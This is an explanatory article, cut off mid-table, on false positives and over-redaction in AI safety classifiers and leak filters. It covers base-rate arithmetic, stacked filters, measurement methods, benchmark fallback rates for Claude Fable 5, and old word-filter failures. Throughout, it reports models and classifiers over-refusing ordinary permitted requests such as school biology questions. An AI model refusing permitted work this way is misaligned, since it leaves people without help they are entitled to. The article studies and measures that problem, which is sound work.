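# Over-redaction and false positives in AI content guardrails

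## How output filters work and why most flags can be wrong

An output filter is a program, separate from the main AI model, that checks the model's text before or while it reaches the user. Companies that build products on large language models (the text-generating programs behind chatbots) use output filters to stop dangerous instructions, prevent leaks of personal data and passwords, and catch copies of copyrighted works. "Guardrail" is a broader term that also covers checks on what the user types.

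Many of these filters are themselves trained models. A safety classifier scores how likely an exchange (a request and its answer) is to be harmful, and acts when the score passes a threshold. A leak filter looks for text that should not be disclosed. It often redacts the answer, removing or masking the suspect text and leaving the rest in place.

Both kinds of filter make mistakes. A false positive is harmless content that the filter flags. Over-redaction is hiding text that the policy did not require the filter to hide. When these mistakes happen, the user receives an answer with text missing, an answer from a weaker model, or nothing. Harmful exchanges are rare in most products, so a filter's advertised error rate is a poor guide to how many of its flags are mistakes. A filter can leave 99.5% of harmless exchanges untouched and still be wrong nearly every time it flags something.

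### From request to answer

Suppose a parent asks a pharmacy's chatbot how much paracetamol would be dangerous for a small child and which pharmacist is on duty tonight. The request is harmless, but it mentions an overdose and asks for a person's name.

Filters check the request first. AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works* describes how Amazon's cloud filtering service evaluates the input against every policy the operator has switched on, in parallel to save time. If any policy triggers, the user gets a message that the operator wrote in advance, and the service discards the model's work. Microsoft's cloud platform has similar filters. Its classifiers cover hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, with four severity levels each, and operators can add detectors for attempts to break the model's rules and for known text or source code. The parent's question could score on the self-harm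 scale.

If the question passes, the model starts writing its answer. Some output filters wait for the complete text, while others check it as the model writes. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter of the second kind for Anthropic's Claude models. The classifier first assesses the prompt alone, then checks the answer in small batches of tokens (words or pieces of words), always together with the prompt. If such a filter stops an answer partway through, the user has already read the beginning.

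What happens next depends on the operator's settings. An answer that triggers no filter goes out unchanged. A leak filter may mask part of the answer. AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* lists tags such as {NAME} and {EMAIL} as replacements, so the parent would see {NAME} instead of the name of the person on duty. A filter may also block the whole answer and substitute the prepared message, though the operator still pays for the blocked text. Or the product may hand the flagged request to a less capable model, which is called fallback. Anthropic chose this for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, with an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answering the flagged requests and a notice informing the user of the switch.

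Amazon's service also has a detect mode, in which the filter records what it finds but takes no action. Operators can use it to count how many flags a new filter would raise before the filter affects users.

### Refusals that come from the model

The main model can also decline a request on its own. Declining a harmless request is called over-refusal, and changing the filter settings won't fix it. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, a guide for programmers, distinguishes these cases by what the program receives. If a classifier interrupts an answer, the response includes a machine-readable stop reason, "refusal", and usually a policy category. If the input fails a validation check, the program receives an ordinary error code. If the model itself refuses, the program receives normal text in the same format as any other answer.

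These differences determine how an operator can count refusals. A classifier refusal is returned as a successful response, so monitoring that checks only for errors will miss it. The model's own refusals have no marker, so someone has to find them by examining the text.

*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) shows how easily a model's own refusals can be mistaken for blocks by a filter. The experiment gave 100 harmless prompts to a small open model, first with no safeguard and then with each of seven safeguards, and counted the prompts that went unanswered. With no safeguard, the model refused 8. The count was also 8 with each of two simple text filters, which means the filters blocked nothing themselves. With a system prompt (standing instructions placed ahead of the conversation) that primed the model to refuse, the count rose to 39, all of them refusals by the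 model. The simplest way to find out how many failures a filter causes is to run the same prompts with it switched off.

### Four outcomes and the measures built on them

Each exchange is either harmful or harmless under the policy, and the filter either flags it or lets it through. The table gives the name of each of the four combinations. The counts are hypothetical, based on 1,000,000 exchanges, of which 100 are harmful, and a filter that flags 95% of the harmful exchanges and 0.5% of the harmless ones.

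| | Filter flags it | Filter lets it through |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful exchange (100) | True positive: 95 | False negative: 5 |
| Harmless exchange (999,900) | False positive: about 5,000 | True negative: about 994,900 |

Four measures follow from these counts:

- Recall is the share of harmful exchanges that the filter flags: 95 of 100, or 95%.
- The false-positive rate is the share of harmless exchanges that it flags: about 5,000 of 999,900, or 0.5%.
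- Precision is the share of flags that are right: 95 of about 5,095, or 1.9%.
- The base rate is the share of all exchanges that the filter should flag: 100 in 1,000,000, or 0.01%.

The false-positive rate and precision both depend on the same 5,000 mistakes, but the first compares them with all harmless exchanges and the second with all flags. The false-positive rate matters to a user with a harmless request because it is the chance of being stopped. Precision matters to anyone who acts on a flag, for example by suspending an account. Overall accuracy is of little use to either, because a filter that never flagged anything would be right about 99.99% of exchanges, compared with 99.5% for the filter in the table.

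The word "positive" needs to be defined for each classifier because it can mean letting a user in or stopping one. *How to handle mistakes while using AI to block attacks* (Bursztein, 2018) discusses a classifier that decides whether to return a locked account to the person claiming it. In that case, a false positive is a hacker who gets in, and a false negative is a legitimate user who stays locked out. For an output filter, the positive result is a flag, so a false positive is a harmless user who gets stopped.

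### Why rare harm makes for wrong flags

The link between these measures takes three steps. Let *N* be the number of exchanges.

1. The harmful exchanges number *N* × base rate, and the filter rightly flags *N* × base rate × recall of them.
2. The harmless exchanges number *N* × (1 − base rate), and the filter wrongly flags *N* × (1 − base rate) × false-positive rate of them.
3. Precision is the number of right flags divided by all flags. *N* appears in every term and cancels.

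The result is:

precision = (recall × base rate) / (recall × base rate + false-positive rate × (1 − base rate))

This is Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for converting the probability that a harmful exchange is flagged into the probability that a flagged exchange is harmful. With recall at 95% and 100 harmful exchanges in a million, a false-positive rate of 0.5% gives about 5,000 wrong flags and 1.9% precision. Cutting the rate to 0.05% leaves about 500 wrong flags and raises precision to 16%. For half the flags to be right, the filter can wrongly flag only 95 of the 999,900 harmless exchanges, a rate of about 0.0095%. When harm is rare, most flags are wrong unless the false-positive rate is lower than the base rate multiplied by recall.

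Better recall barely improves precision. If the filter with the 0.5% rate caught all 100 harmful exchanges instead of 95, its precision would rise from 1.9% to 2.0%.

Computer security faced this problem long before chatbots. Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) considers a small computer installation that writes 1,000,000 log records a day and suffers two break-ins, each affecting about 10 records. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2% of alarms would be real. Axelsson worried that the security officer would soon learn to ignore them. An output filter usually acts without human review, so a wrong flag affects the user directly. Erbacher's *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022)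 found that the field still had no clear idea of what counts as a low false-alarm rate.

The answer depends on the traffic. The next table, again an illustration, holds recall at 95% and shows precision for three base rates.

| Harmful share of traffic | False-positive rate 0.5% | 0.05% | 0.0095% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.9% | 16% | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 16% | 66% | 91% |
| 1 in 100 | 66% | 95% | 99% |

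Spam filtering is well beyond the bottom row, so intuitions from email mislead. Bursztein reports that Gmail sends 0.05% of good messages to the spam folder and lets 0.1% of spam through. If half of incoming mail were spam, more than 99.9% of that filter's flags would be right. With the same false-positive rate, 16% of flags would be right when one exchange in 10,000 is harmful.

Test sets mislead in the same way because developers often test a filter on roughly equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples. On such a set, the filter with 95% recall and a 0.5% false-positive rate has a precision of 99.5%. Recall and the false-positive rate can carry over to live traffic if the test examples resemble it, but precision can do so only if the base rate is also the same.

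The base rate is hard to know. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania, which happens to match the 1 in 10,000 rate in the worked example. OpenAI cautions that because these events are so rare, small differences in measurement can change the reported numbers considerably. It also accepts some false positives to achieve useful recall, and compares the problem to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000.

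The first table has 5,095 flags but only 100 harmful exchanges, so an operator who counts each flag as an incident would overstate the number of incidents by a factor of about fifty. A rough check on precision needs no labelled data. Correct flags cannot outnumber harmful exchanges, so precision cannot exceed the base rate divided by the share of all traffic flagged. If one exchange in 10,000 is harmful and the filter flags 0.05% of all exchanges, at least four flags in five are wrong.

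A filter can have low precision and still be worth using. About 53 wrong flags for each right one may be acceptable if the right one blocks instructions for a weapon, but too many if it blocks a swear word.

### How small rates add up over a session

People usually send more than one request, which raises their chance of getting a wrong flag. If each harmless exchange has a chance *f* of being wrongly flagged, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrong flag in *n* exchanges is 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ. At 0.05% per exchange, that is 4.9% over 100 exchanges and 39% over 1,000. An agent (a model that works through a long task in many steps) could reach 1,000 exchanges on one job. These figures are also illustrative.

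A filter that checks an answer as it streams can fire on each new batch of tokens, so the risk of a false positive adds up within a single answer. Cunningham and colleagues ran into this problem when training a probe, a classifier that reads the main model's internal activity and uses very little compute. They averaged its scores over 16 tokens at a time, since otherwise one token with an unusually high score could flag a whole harmless answer.

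The assumption that repeated attempts are independent seldom holds, partly because the filter's input still includes the earlier conversation. Anthropic tells programmers that continuing after a classifier refusal without removing or rephrasing the turn that caused it will lead to more refusals, and that resending a refused request to the same model usually fails too.

Errors cluster even more tightly by subject. When Claude Fable 5 came out, more than 95% of sessions involved no fallback to the older model, but Anthropic had set its safeguards to send most biology and chemistry requests there. A biochemist would have triggered the filter all day, even though a novelist might never have encountered it. Anthropic has since retrained the biology classifier to trigger on many fewer harmless requests.

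The same rate of wrong flags per exchange can affect users very differently, depending on how the errors are spread across sessions. At a rate of 0.05%, 10,000 sessions of 100 harmless exchanges each would contain 500 wrong flags. If the errors are independent, about 488 sessions contain at least one, and most of those contain exactly one, so many people suffer a small annoyance. If the errors cluster as tightly as possible, every exchange is flagged in five sessions and none in the other 9,995, which makes the product useless to a handful of people.

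### Rates per query, session, task and user

Converting a rate per session into a rate per exchange requires knowing how the errors cluster. If 5% of sessions contain a flag and each session has 100 exchanges, anywhere from 0.05% to 5% of exchanges could be flagged. A developer that reports flags in 5% of sessions may therefore have a stricter or looser filter than one that reports flags in 0.5% of queries.

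False-positive rates per session also vary widely with the detector and how its developers set the threshold. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) reports a test on about 1,000 ordinary chat sessions with 2 to 16 user turns each. Each detector's threshold was set to catch 90% of the risky conversations in a benchmark. One detector wrongly flagged 11.6% of the ordinary sessions, and 20% when its threshold was set on a reworded version of the same benchmark. Two others flagged none. Longer sessions give a detector more text to misjudge, so even per-session rates are comparable only if the sessions are of similar length.

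One wrong flag at step 900 of an agent's job can ruin the whole job, so the rate of wrong flags per task may look far worse than the rate per step. A rate per user means little without a time period, and heavy users have more chances to be wrongly flagged.

The base rate also depends on the unit being judged. OpenAI estimates that possible signs of psychosis or mania appear in 0.01% of messages but among 0.07% of users active in a given week. A detector with 95% recall and a 0.5% false-positive rate would have a precision of 1.9% if it judged messages and about 12% if it judged users by the week. Axelsson faced the same problem with log files, where a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 meant ten false alarms a day if the unit was a single record but one a day if it was an event of ten records.

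The choice of harmless traffic for the denominator matters just as much. Alotaibi and Ahmed set several of their safeguards to block 1% of a collection of general instructions. They then tried harmless prompts written as close counterparts to harmful ones. With one of those safeguards, a probe, 26 of 100 prompts went unanswered, compared with 8 with no safeguard. Neither 1% nor 26% is the filter's true rate, because each figure applies to a different kind of traffic.

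Many published figures are flag rates, which count right and wrong flags together, because nobody has labelled the live traffic. The flag rate is close to the false-positive rate when harmful content is very rare, but the two diverge as it becomes more common.

### What happens when filters are stacked

Most products run several filters at once, and usually any one of them can block an answer. Yang (2026) points out in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* that a harmful item gets through only if every filter misses it, while a harmless one is blocked if any filter flags it. The combined false-positive rate is therefore at least the highest individual rate and at most the sum of the individual rates. If the filters' errors are independent, it equals 1 minus the product of the rates at which each filter passes harmless items.

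A system with four category classifiers that each check both the request and the answer runs eight checks on every exchange. If each check has a false-positive rate of 0.05% and their errors are independent, together they wrongly flag about 0.4% of harmless exchanges. In the example of a million exchanges, that is about 4,000 wrong flags. If the system catches the same 95 harmful exchanges as a single filter, precision falls from 16% to 2.3%.

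Adding a second filter can improve recall less than hoped. Yang measured misses on 560 dangerous actions of the kind an AI agent might propose, such as deleting a database. Two language models acting as judges each missed 10.5% of them. Both missed the same action in 5.2% of cases, compared with the 1.1% expected if their errors were independent. When one judge was paired with a set of fixed text-matching rules, both missed only 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected from independent errors. These figures count a referral to a human as a catch. A second filter of the same kind as the first may therefore add little protection. The actions came from prepared collections and no attacker adapted to the filters, so misses could well be more frequent in real use.

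Two filters that block the same harmless requests cause fewer false alarms in total than two that block different ones. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven safeguards on 100 harmless prompts, and the worst single safeguard left 39 unanswered. When each safeguard ran alone, 60 prompts were refused by at least one of them, well under the 81 expected if their errors were independent. When all seven ran together, however, they refused 83, including 23 that no safeguard had refused alone. Two of the seven change how the model generates its answer, so the others had altered text and altered internal activity to work on. The prompts were deliberately difficult and the model was small and old, so these percentages are weak evidence about current products, but the result gives operators good reason to test the whole stack rather than add up results from its parts.

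Filters in series behave differently. In the final system of Cunningham and colleagues, a probe that uses little compute checks every exchange and passes the suspicious ones to a stronger classifier. The system then decides whether to refuse based on a score that combines the two. During a month-long trial on live traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges onward, while the complete system flagged only 0.05% of queries. A first stage that flags too many exchanges does little harm here because its flags lead to a closer check rather than a refusal.

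The false-positive rates of the two stages multiply. If the first stage flags 5.5% of harmless exchanges and the second wrongly confirms 1% of those, the combined false-positive rate is 0.055%. Recall falls in the same way, because a harmful exchange must trigger both stages to be caught. If the first stage catches 98% of harmful exchanges and the second catches 97% of those, the combined recall is 95%.

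## Measuring how often safety classifiers block harmless requests

To calculate a false-positive rate, a tester needs to know how many exchanges were harmless and how many of those the filter flagged. The filter's log records the flags but not which exchanges were harmless, so testers either collect harmless prompts in advance or label a sample of live traffic afterwards. Both methods need a written policy on what the filter should stop, because that policy determines which requests count as harmless.

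### A false positive depends on the policy

After redeploying Claude Fable 5 in July 2026, Anthropic published the rules its cybersecurity classifiers are meant to follow. The rules sort requests into four categories. "Dual use" means that the same work is useful to both attackers and defenders.

| Category | Examples | Intended behavior |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, malware development, moving stolen data out of a network | Block all of it |
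| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing (breaking into a system to test its defenses), writing exploits | Block it until Anthropic can better limit access to known good actors |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
| Benign use | Debugging, patching, log analysis, taking malware apart to study it | Allow it |

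Under this policy, the classifier should block a consultant's request for help breaking into a client's network, even when the client has given permission and the work is harmless. That block counts as a true positive, though the consultant would call it a mistake. It is less clear whether a block on low-risk dual use counts as a false positive, because Anthropic defines false positives as blocks on genuinely benign prompts but also describes the low-risk category as not highly concerning.

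The measured rate of false positives can change several times over depending on which requests count as harmless. In a hypothetical example, a filter receives 1,000 cybersecurity requests: 50 prohibited, 150 high-risk, 300 low-risk and 500 benign. It blocks all the prohibited and high-risk requests, 120 low-risk requests and 25 benign ones. Of the 150 high-risk requests, 140 come from people authorized to do the work.

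| What the tester counts as harmless | Harmless requests | Wrongly blocked | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign use only | 500 | 25 | 5% |
| Benign and low-risk dual use | 800 | 145 | 18% |
| Both of those, plus authorized high-risk work | 940 | 285 | 30% |

The filter does exactly the same thing in every row.

Labellers who have the policy can still struggle to apply it, because some of its distinctions depend on facts outside the conversation. Looking for a software flaw is low-risk if other models or tools can already find that flaw, and high-risk if widely available models cannot easily do so, so the right label for a request can change when a competitor releases a better model. Legitimate penetration testing differs from the criminal kind in who is doing the work and what permission they have, and the text of a request seldom proves either.

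Anthropic deliberately set Fable 5's classifier to block almost all biology queries at launch, yet it called the blocks on legitimate biology questions false positives. Blocking a school biology question followed the classifier's rule, but Anthropic counted it as an error because the question didn't pose the harm it wanted to prevent. Most outside testers have also judged blocks by harm rather than by the classifier's rule.

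### Fixed sets of harmless prompts

The best-known early test sets were built for models rather than filters. XSTest (Röttger and colleagues, 2023) has 250 safe prompts, such as a question about how to kill a computer process, that a model might refuse because of an alarming word. OR-Bench (Cui and colleagues, 2024) expanded the idea to about 80,000 machine-written prompts. Testers using either set look for refusals in the answers, which does not show whether the model or a filter was responsible.

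To test a filter, testers need to record its own signal for each prompt, such as the stop reason Anthropic returns with a classifier refusal. Inspect, the evaluation software from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), can switch to a fallback model, but only when a safety classifier refuses a prompt. Testers can name up to three fallback models, which Inspect tries in order. If the main model declines in its own words, Inspect keeps that answer, so testers can count the two kinds of refusal separately.

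With such records, testers can use ordinary capability benchmarks as sets of mostly harmless prompts. Much of the independent evidence on Fable 5 comes from benchmarks designed to measure how well models solve problems rather than how filters behave.

Fixed test sets are easy to reuse, and anyone with access to the model can run them, but their size makes low false-positive rates hard to measure. If a filter blocks none of *n* randomly chosen harmless prompts, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its false-positive rate is about 3.7/*n*. A perfect result on XSTest's 250 safe prompts would be compatible with a rate of up to 1.5%. To show that the rate is below 0.05%, a tester would need to run about 7,400 prompts with no blocks.

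Whoever builds a fixed test set chooses its mix of subjects, which may be very different from the mix in real use. A developer can also train its classifier on a public test set, and a good score on that set is then weak evidence of how the classifier will handle new requests.

Single-prompt tests also miss blocks that occur partway through a task. LatchBio, a biology software company, tested Fable 5.1, the September 2026 successor to Fable 5, on biological data analysis. On several of its benchmarks, most refusals came after the model had begun work. In the median such case, the model had written about 1,900 tokens and run four commands before the block. In 40% of these cases, it had opened a file in a format used for single-cell data. LatchBio suspects that reading the raw data led to the blocks.

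### Sampling live traffic

Live traffic has the right mix of subjects by definition, and there is a lot of it. What it lacks is labels. The share of traffic flagged still gives a limit on the false-positive rate, because every flag falls on either a harmful exchange or a harmless one:

flag rate = base rate × recall + (1 − base rate) × false-positive rate

The flag rate is a weighted average of recall and the false-positive rate. As long as the filter flags a larger share of harmful exchanges than of harmless ones, the flag rate is an upper limit on the false-positive rate, and measuring it requires no labelling.

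When harmful exchanges are rare, the flag rate is a close upper limit on the false-positive rate. The share of exchanges flagged correctly can't exceed the share that are harmful (the base rate), so the false-positive rate must be at least (flag rate − base rate) / (1 − base rate). Cunningham and colleagues' final system flagged 0.05% of live queries. If one query in 10,000 was harmful, its false-positive rate was between 0.04% and 0.05%. If four in 10,000 were harmful, it was between 0.01% and 0.05%. At five in 10,000 or more, the lower limit is zero because every flag could have been correct.

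More than 95% of early Fable 5 sessions involved no fallback. If harmful sessions triggered the filter more often than harmless ones, fewer than 5% of harmless sessions were affected.

Labelling exchanges narrows the range, and it is more efficient to sample from the flagged ones, because a random 10,000 exchanges would contain only about five flags at a flag rate of 0.05%. Suppose reviewers read 400 randomly chosen flags and judge 320 of them harmless. Then about 80% of flags are wrong, with a 95% confidence interval of 76% to 84%, and the false-positive rate is about 0.04%. To find out what the filter missed, reviewers also have to read unflagged exchanges, and many more of them.

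Live samples can also mislead, because users' behavior can change the measured rate of false positives while the filter stays the same. If a biochemist gives up on a product after a day of blocks, she sends no more requests and the rate can fall. A frustrated user who sends the same question six times can raise it.

Outsiders usually cannot measure false positives in real traffic, because the developer holds the data and labelling it means reading private conversations. Anthropic began requiring 30 days' retention of all traffic on Fable 5 and models of similar capability, partly to help find false positives. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter *The Batch*, reports that the ARC Prize Foundation declined to run its verified reasoning tests on Fable 5 because Anthropic would have retained the foundation's private questions under this rule.

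### The June 2026 tests of Claude Fable 5

Several organizations tested Fable 5 around its release on June 9, 2026, and their figures seem at first to contradict Anthropic's. The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis (2026) tested the model before release and recorded fallbacks to Claude Opus 4.8 on about 8% of the benchmark tasks in its Intelligence Index. The rate was 9% on both Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, and the company's own test of factual knowledge. Most of the fallbacks involved science questions.

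Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026), a benchmarking company's results page, reports a high rate of refusals, especially on biology and cybersecurity. The company therefore ran its tests with Opus 4.8 as a fallback, and the page lists a score of 93.18% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. According to *The Batch*, when Vals AI counted every refusal as a failure, the score fell to 55.56% and the model dropped from second place to 94th. On the broader Vals Index, the same change lowered the score only from 75.14% to 74.92%.

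A drop in score gives a range for the refusal rate. If both GPQA scores come from the same answers, the 37.6-point difference is the share of questions that Fable 5's filter stopped and Opus 4.8 then answered correctly. Opus 4.8 may also have answered some of the stopped questions wrongly, and those would be among the 6.8% that were wrong under both methods. The filter would therefore have stopped between 37.6% and 44.4% of the questions.

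*Agents' Last Exam* (2026) introduces a benchmark of more than 1,000 long professional tasks, which its developers wrote with over 250 industry experts. *The Batch* reports that Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks. "Refused" is imprecise, because the article also describes the system switching to Opus 4.8 partway through a task. The switch was recorded only in a separate log, which testers had to search to find out which model had done the work.

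Differences in subject matter alone could produce most of this spread. The last column shows how common questions on biology, chemistry and medicine would have to be to produce each result if a filter blocked 71% of them and nothing else. The 71% figure comes from the small probe described below.

| Tester | Unit | Reported or inferred rate | Share of biology, chemistry and medicine needed |
|---|---|---|---|
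| Anthropic | Session | Under 5% | Under 7% |
| Artificial Analysis | Benchmark task | About 8% | About 11% |
| *Agents' Last Exam* | Long task | About 35% | About 49% |
| Vals AI, GPQA Diamond | Science question | 38% to 44% | 53% to 62% |

The real filters also covered cybersecurity and attempts to copy the model's abilities, so the last column is only an illustration. It shows that the same filter can block under 5% of ordinary sessions but about 40% of the questions on a science exam.

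Longer tasks also give a classifier more chances to block a harmless step. A false positive rate of 0.43% per step would interrupt 35% of an agent's 100-step tasks if the errors were independent. Digital Applied (2026), a marketing agency's blog, reports, citing Anthropic's documentation, that 20.9% of Fable 5's trials on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, hit a safety refusal and fell back midway.

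The 35% figure is uncertain because it is hard to reconcile with the pass rates *The Batch* also gives for the same benchmark: 22.8% on tasks that Fable 5 completed alone, 17.6% on tasks diverted to Opus 4.8, and 22.0% overall. If the overall rate is an average of the other two, weighted by the number of tasks, only about 15% of tasks were diverted. If 35% had been diverted, the overall rate would have been about 21.0%. The evaluators may have counted refusals and diversions differently, or computed the pass rates on different sets of tasks. The 35% figure is therefore less certain than the GPQA range, which follows directly from two scores on one set of questions.

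None of these results is strictly a false-positive rate. Anthropic's traffic presumably included some harmful requests, and professional or command-line tasks can include security work that the classifier is supposed to block under the policy. The GPQA result comes closest because the questions are academic, but a tester would still have to check each question against the policy.

### A small probe with 120 exam questions

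*Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, an unsigned and undated report, describes a simpler test. It used 120 questions, the first 15 in each of eight subjects from MMLU, a widely used collection of multiple-choice exam questions. A script sent each question separately to Fable 5 through Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and asked for only the letter of the answer. It then did the same with Opus 4.8.

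Opus 4.8 answered all 120 questions. Fable 5's filter blocked 43, or 36%. The blocked questions included one about natural selection in giraffes and one about how many phases of a three-component mixture can exist in equilibrium. The control run makes it unlikely that the wording of the instructions or a fault in the script caused the blocks.

Fifteen questions per subject is a small sample, so each rate needs limits. The table adds exact 95% limits, calculated from the reported counts.

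| Subject | Blocked | Rate | 95% limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 of 15 | 100% | 78% to 100% |
| Virology | 11 of 15 | 73% | 45% to 92% |
| College chemistry | 9 of 15 | 60% | 32% to 84% |
| College medicine | 8 of 15 | 53% | 27% to 79% |
| Computer security | 0 of 15 | 0% | 0% to 22% |
| Mathematics, philosophy and econometrics | 0 of 45 | 0% | 0% to 8% |

"Exact" means the limits are calculated from the probabilities of the possible counts rather than from a bell-curve approximation, which is unreliable at 0% and 100%. For biology, the lower limit is the true rate *p* at which 15 blocks in 15 would happen only 2.5% of the time. Solving *p*¹⁵ = 0.025 gives *p* = 0.78. For the 45 questions in unrelated subjects, the upper limit is the rate at which no blocks in 45 would happen only 2.5% of the time. Solving (1 − *p*)⁴⁵ = 0.025 gives *p* = 0.08. Each limit uses 2.5% because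 the total of 5% is split equally between the two ends of the range.

These limits support the probe's main finding, since even the limit most favorable to the filter means that it blocks more than three-quarters of school biology questions of this kind. They give much less support to the author's claim that the filter blocks school biology questions more often than virology questions. The filter let through only four of the 30 questions in the two subjects, all of them in virology. If it treated both subjects alike, all four would fall in the same subject by chance about 10% of the time.

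The 36% block rate depends on the author's choice of subjects. Without the unrelated subjects (mathematics, philosophy and econometrics), it would be 57%, or 43 of 75 questions. If 5% of questions came from biology, chemistry and medicine in equal parts and 95% from the unrelated subjects, the overall rate would be about 3.6%. That last estimate is uncertain because, even with zero blocks in 45 questions, the true rate in the unrelated subjects could be almost 8%, which would raise the total to about 11%. A tester who wants to predict the rate for ordinary users should therefore ask mostly about ordinary subjects, even if nearly all of those questions pass.

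The headline rate also counts every question as harmless, although the author included virology and computer security as subjects where blocks were expected. Without those two subjects, the rate is still 36%, with 32 of 90 questions blocked.

The computer security result seems to conflict with *The Batch*'s report that Vals AI saw nearly 100% refusals on cybersecurity questions. The difference may be that exam questions test concepts, while cybersecurity benchmarks often require a model to find or exploit a flaw. Anthropic's policy lists education and widely known security practices as benign, and the probe's author also suggests that the classifier may target code and operations rather than concepts. But the probe included only 15 security questions, so the filter could still have been blocking up to 22% of security exam questions.

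Other limitations are harder to quantify. The confidence limits assume a random sample, but the questions tested were the first 15 in a file. The script sent each question only once, through one tool, in a format that few real users would choose. The author also warns that Anthropic can change the classifier without changing the model, so the rates apply only to the configuration in place at the time of the test.

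### How the rates changed after June

The filters have changed several times since the probe. Anthropic brought Fable 5 back in July with a new classifier that flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. In August, its revised biology classifier cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in the company's own tests, so the probe's result for school biology is probably out of date.

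Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) still describes refusals as frequent on tasks close to biology and cybersecurity, and this time it includes counts. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, fallback models assisted on 23 of 267 tasks, and counting those as failures lowered the score from 85.02% to 79.03%. On SRE Bench, named for the work of keeping online services running, they assisted on 195 of 262 tasks, and the same recount lowered the score from 22.90% to 10.69%.

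A drop in score can understate how often fallbacks occur, because some assisted tasks fail under either scoring method. On Terminal-Bench, the 6-point difference corresponds to 16 of the 23 assisted tasks, and the other seven failed either way. On SRE Bench, fallbacks affected 74% of tasks, but the score dropped by only 12 points, or 32 tasks, because the other 163 of the 195 assisted tasks failed either way. Vals AI (2026) had used the same double scoring for Claude Opus 5 in July. The model's score on MMLU Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, barely changed, from 91.59% to 91.58%, while its Terminal-Bench score fell from 84.64% to 81.27%.

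The September release also allowed a cleaner comparison, because Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) presents Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 as one model with different levels of safeguards. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, the software blogger paddo (2026) notes that Anthropic's table shows Fable 5.1 scoring 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench. The underlying model is the same, so a difference in ability cannot explain the gap. Paddo attributes it to cybersecurity safeguards being triggered by tasks unrelated to cybersecurity, which would make the blocks false positives under Anthropic's written policy.

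Fable 5.2 followed in November. In early testing across three of Anthropic's products, it produced about 55% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1, according to company figures reported in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026). Cybersecurity blocks fell by about 60% and biology blocks by about 40%. If those were the only two categories, cybersecurity would have accounted for about three-quarters of Fable 5.1's blocks, though this estimate is sensitive to rounding.

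These figures count blocks but don't show which ones were wrong. Anthropic considers the new safeguards as robust as the old ones. If the new filter stops every harmful request the old one stopped, and the traffic was comparable, then the blocks that disappeared were all on harmless requests, and at least 55% of Fable 5.1's blocks under the old filter were false positives. That minimum doesn't hold if Anthropic also narrowed the policy, because some of those blocks would then have been correct under the old rules.

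An outside tester could easily check how the block rate for biology questions has changed, because the 15 school biology questions are public. The original result put the block rate for such questions at 78% or higher. If a current model's filter blocked two of the 15, the upper 95% limit would be about 40%, which would confirm a large improvement. The tester would need about 100 questions to distinguish a block rate of 1% from one of 10%.

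## Finding out why leak filters hide harmless text

In 1996, Doug Blackie tried to open an account with the internet provider AOL and gave his home town as Scunthorpe. The indecency filter in AOL's registration program rejected the English town's name because it contains an obscene word. According to RISKS Digest (1996), a newsletter on computer failures, Blackie found that the program would accept "Sconthorpe", and AOL announced that it would use that spelling in future. *What Made Scunthorpe Famous* (Smith, 2016) quotes a spokeswoman who said AOL had renamed the town to avoid causing offense while technicians worked to remove the block.

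Yahoo's mail service changed certain words in people's messages without telling them. CBS News' *Yahoo! Can Make You Seem Like Yo-Yo* reports Yahoo's confirmation that it did this to stop hackers from spreading viruses. The letters "eval" are a command in JavaScript, a language that runs inside web pages, so the software replaced them with "review". "Evaluate" arrived as "reviewuate" and "medieval" as "medireview". Farber (2002), in *Yahoo's editing word corruption*, reproduces a July 2002 newsletter item that reported 1,150 instances of "medireview" on more than 640 websites, including in university papers and book reviews. The filter had been running for over a year by then. Blackie knew at once that something was wrong, but Yahoo's users saw a complete message with no sign of a change. The newsletter pointed out that replacing the vowels with asterisks would have exposed the problem much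 sooner.

Both filters matched letters inside longer words. Matching only whole words would have prevented the errors with "Scunthorpe" and "medieval", but not the one with the sprinter Tyson Gay. A website's filter replaced the word "gay" in a 2008 news story, changing his surname to "Homosexual". In 2024, Facebook's filters against child exploitation treated "CP" as an abbreviation for child pornography, and the cerebral palsy charity CP Teens UK lost its page for a year. As recently as October 2026, the game publisher Chaosium renamed a fictional god, partly because automatic filters were detecting a racial slur in the name.

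### Seven kinds of detector

Word lists are the oldest detectors that leak filters use. The table compares them with six others. The fifth row mentions a hash, which is a scrambled form of a value that a program can compare without storing the original.

| Detector | Input | Rule | Output | Typical mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | Letters or whole words | Is this text on the list? | The matching text | A town or surname that contains a listed word |
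| Pattern | A run of characters | Does it have the shape of a phone number, date or license? | The text and a type | The digits after a decimal point |
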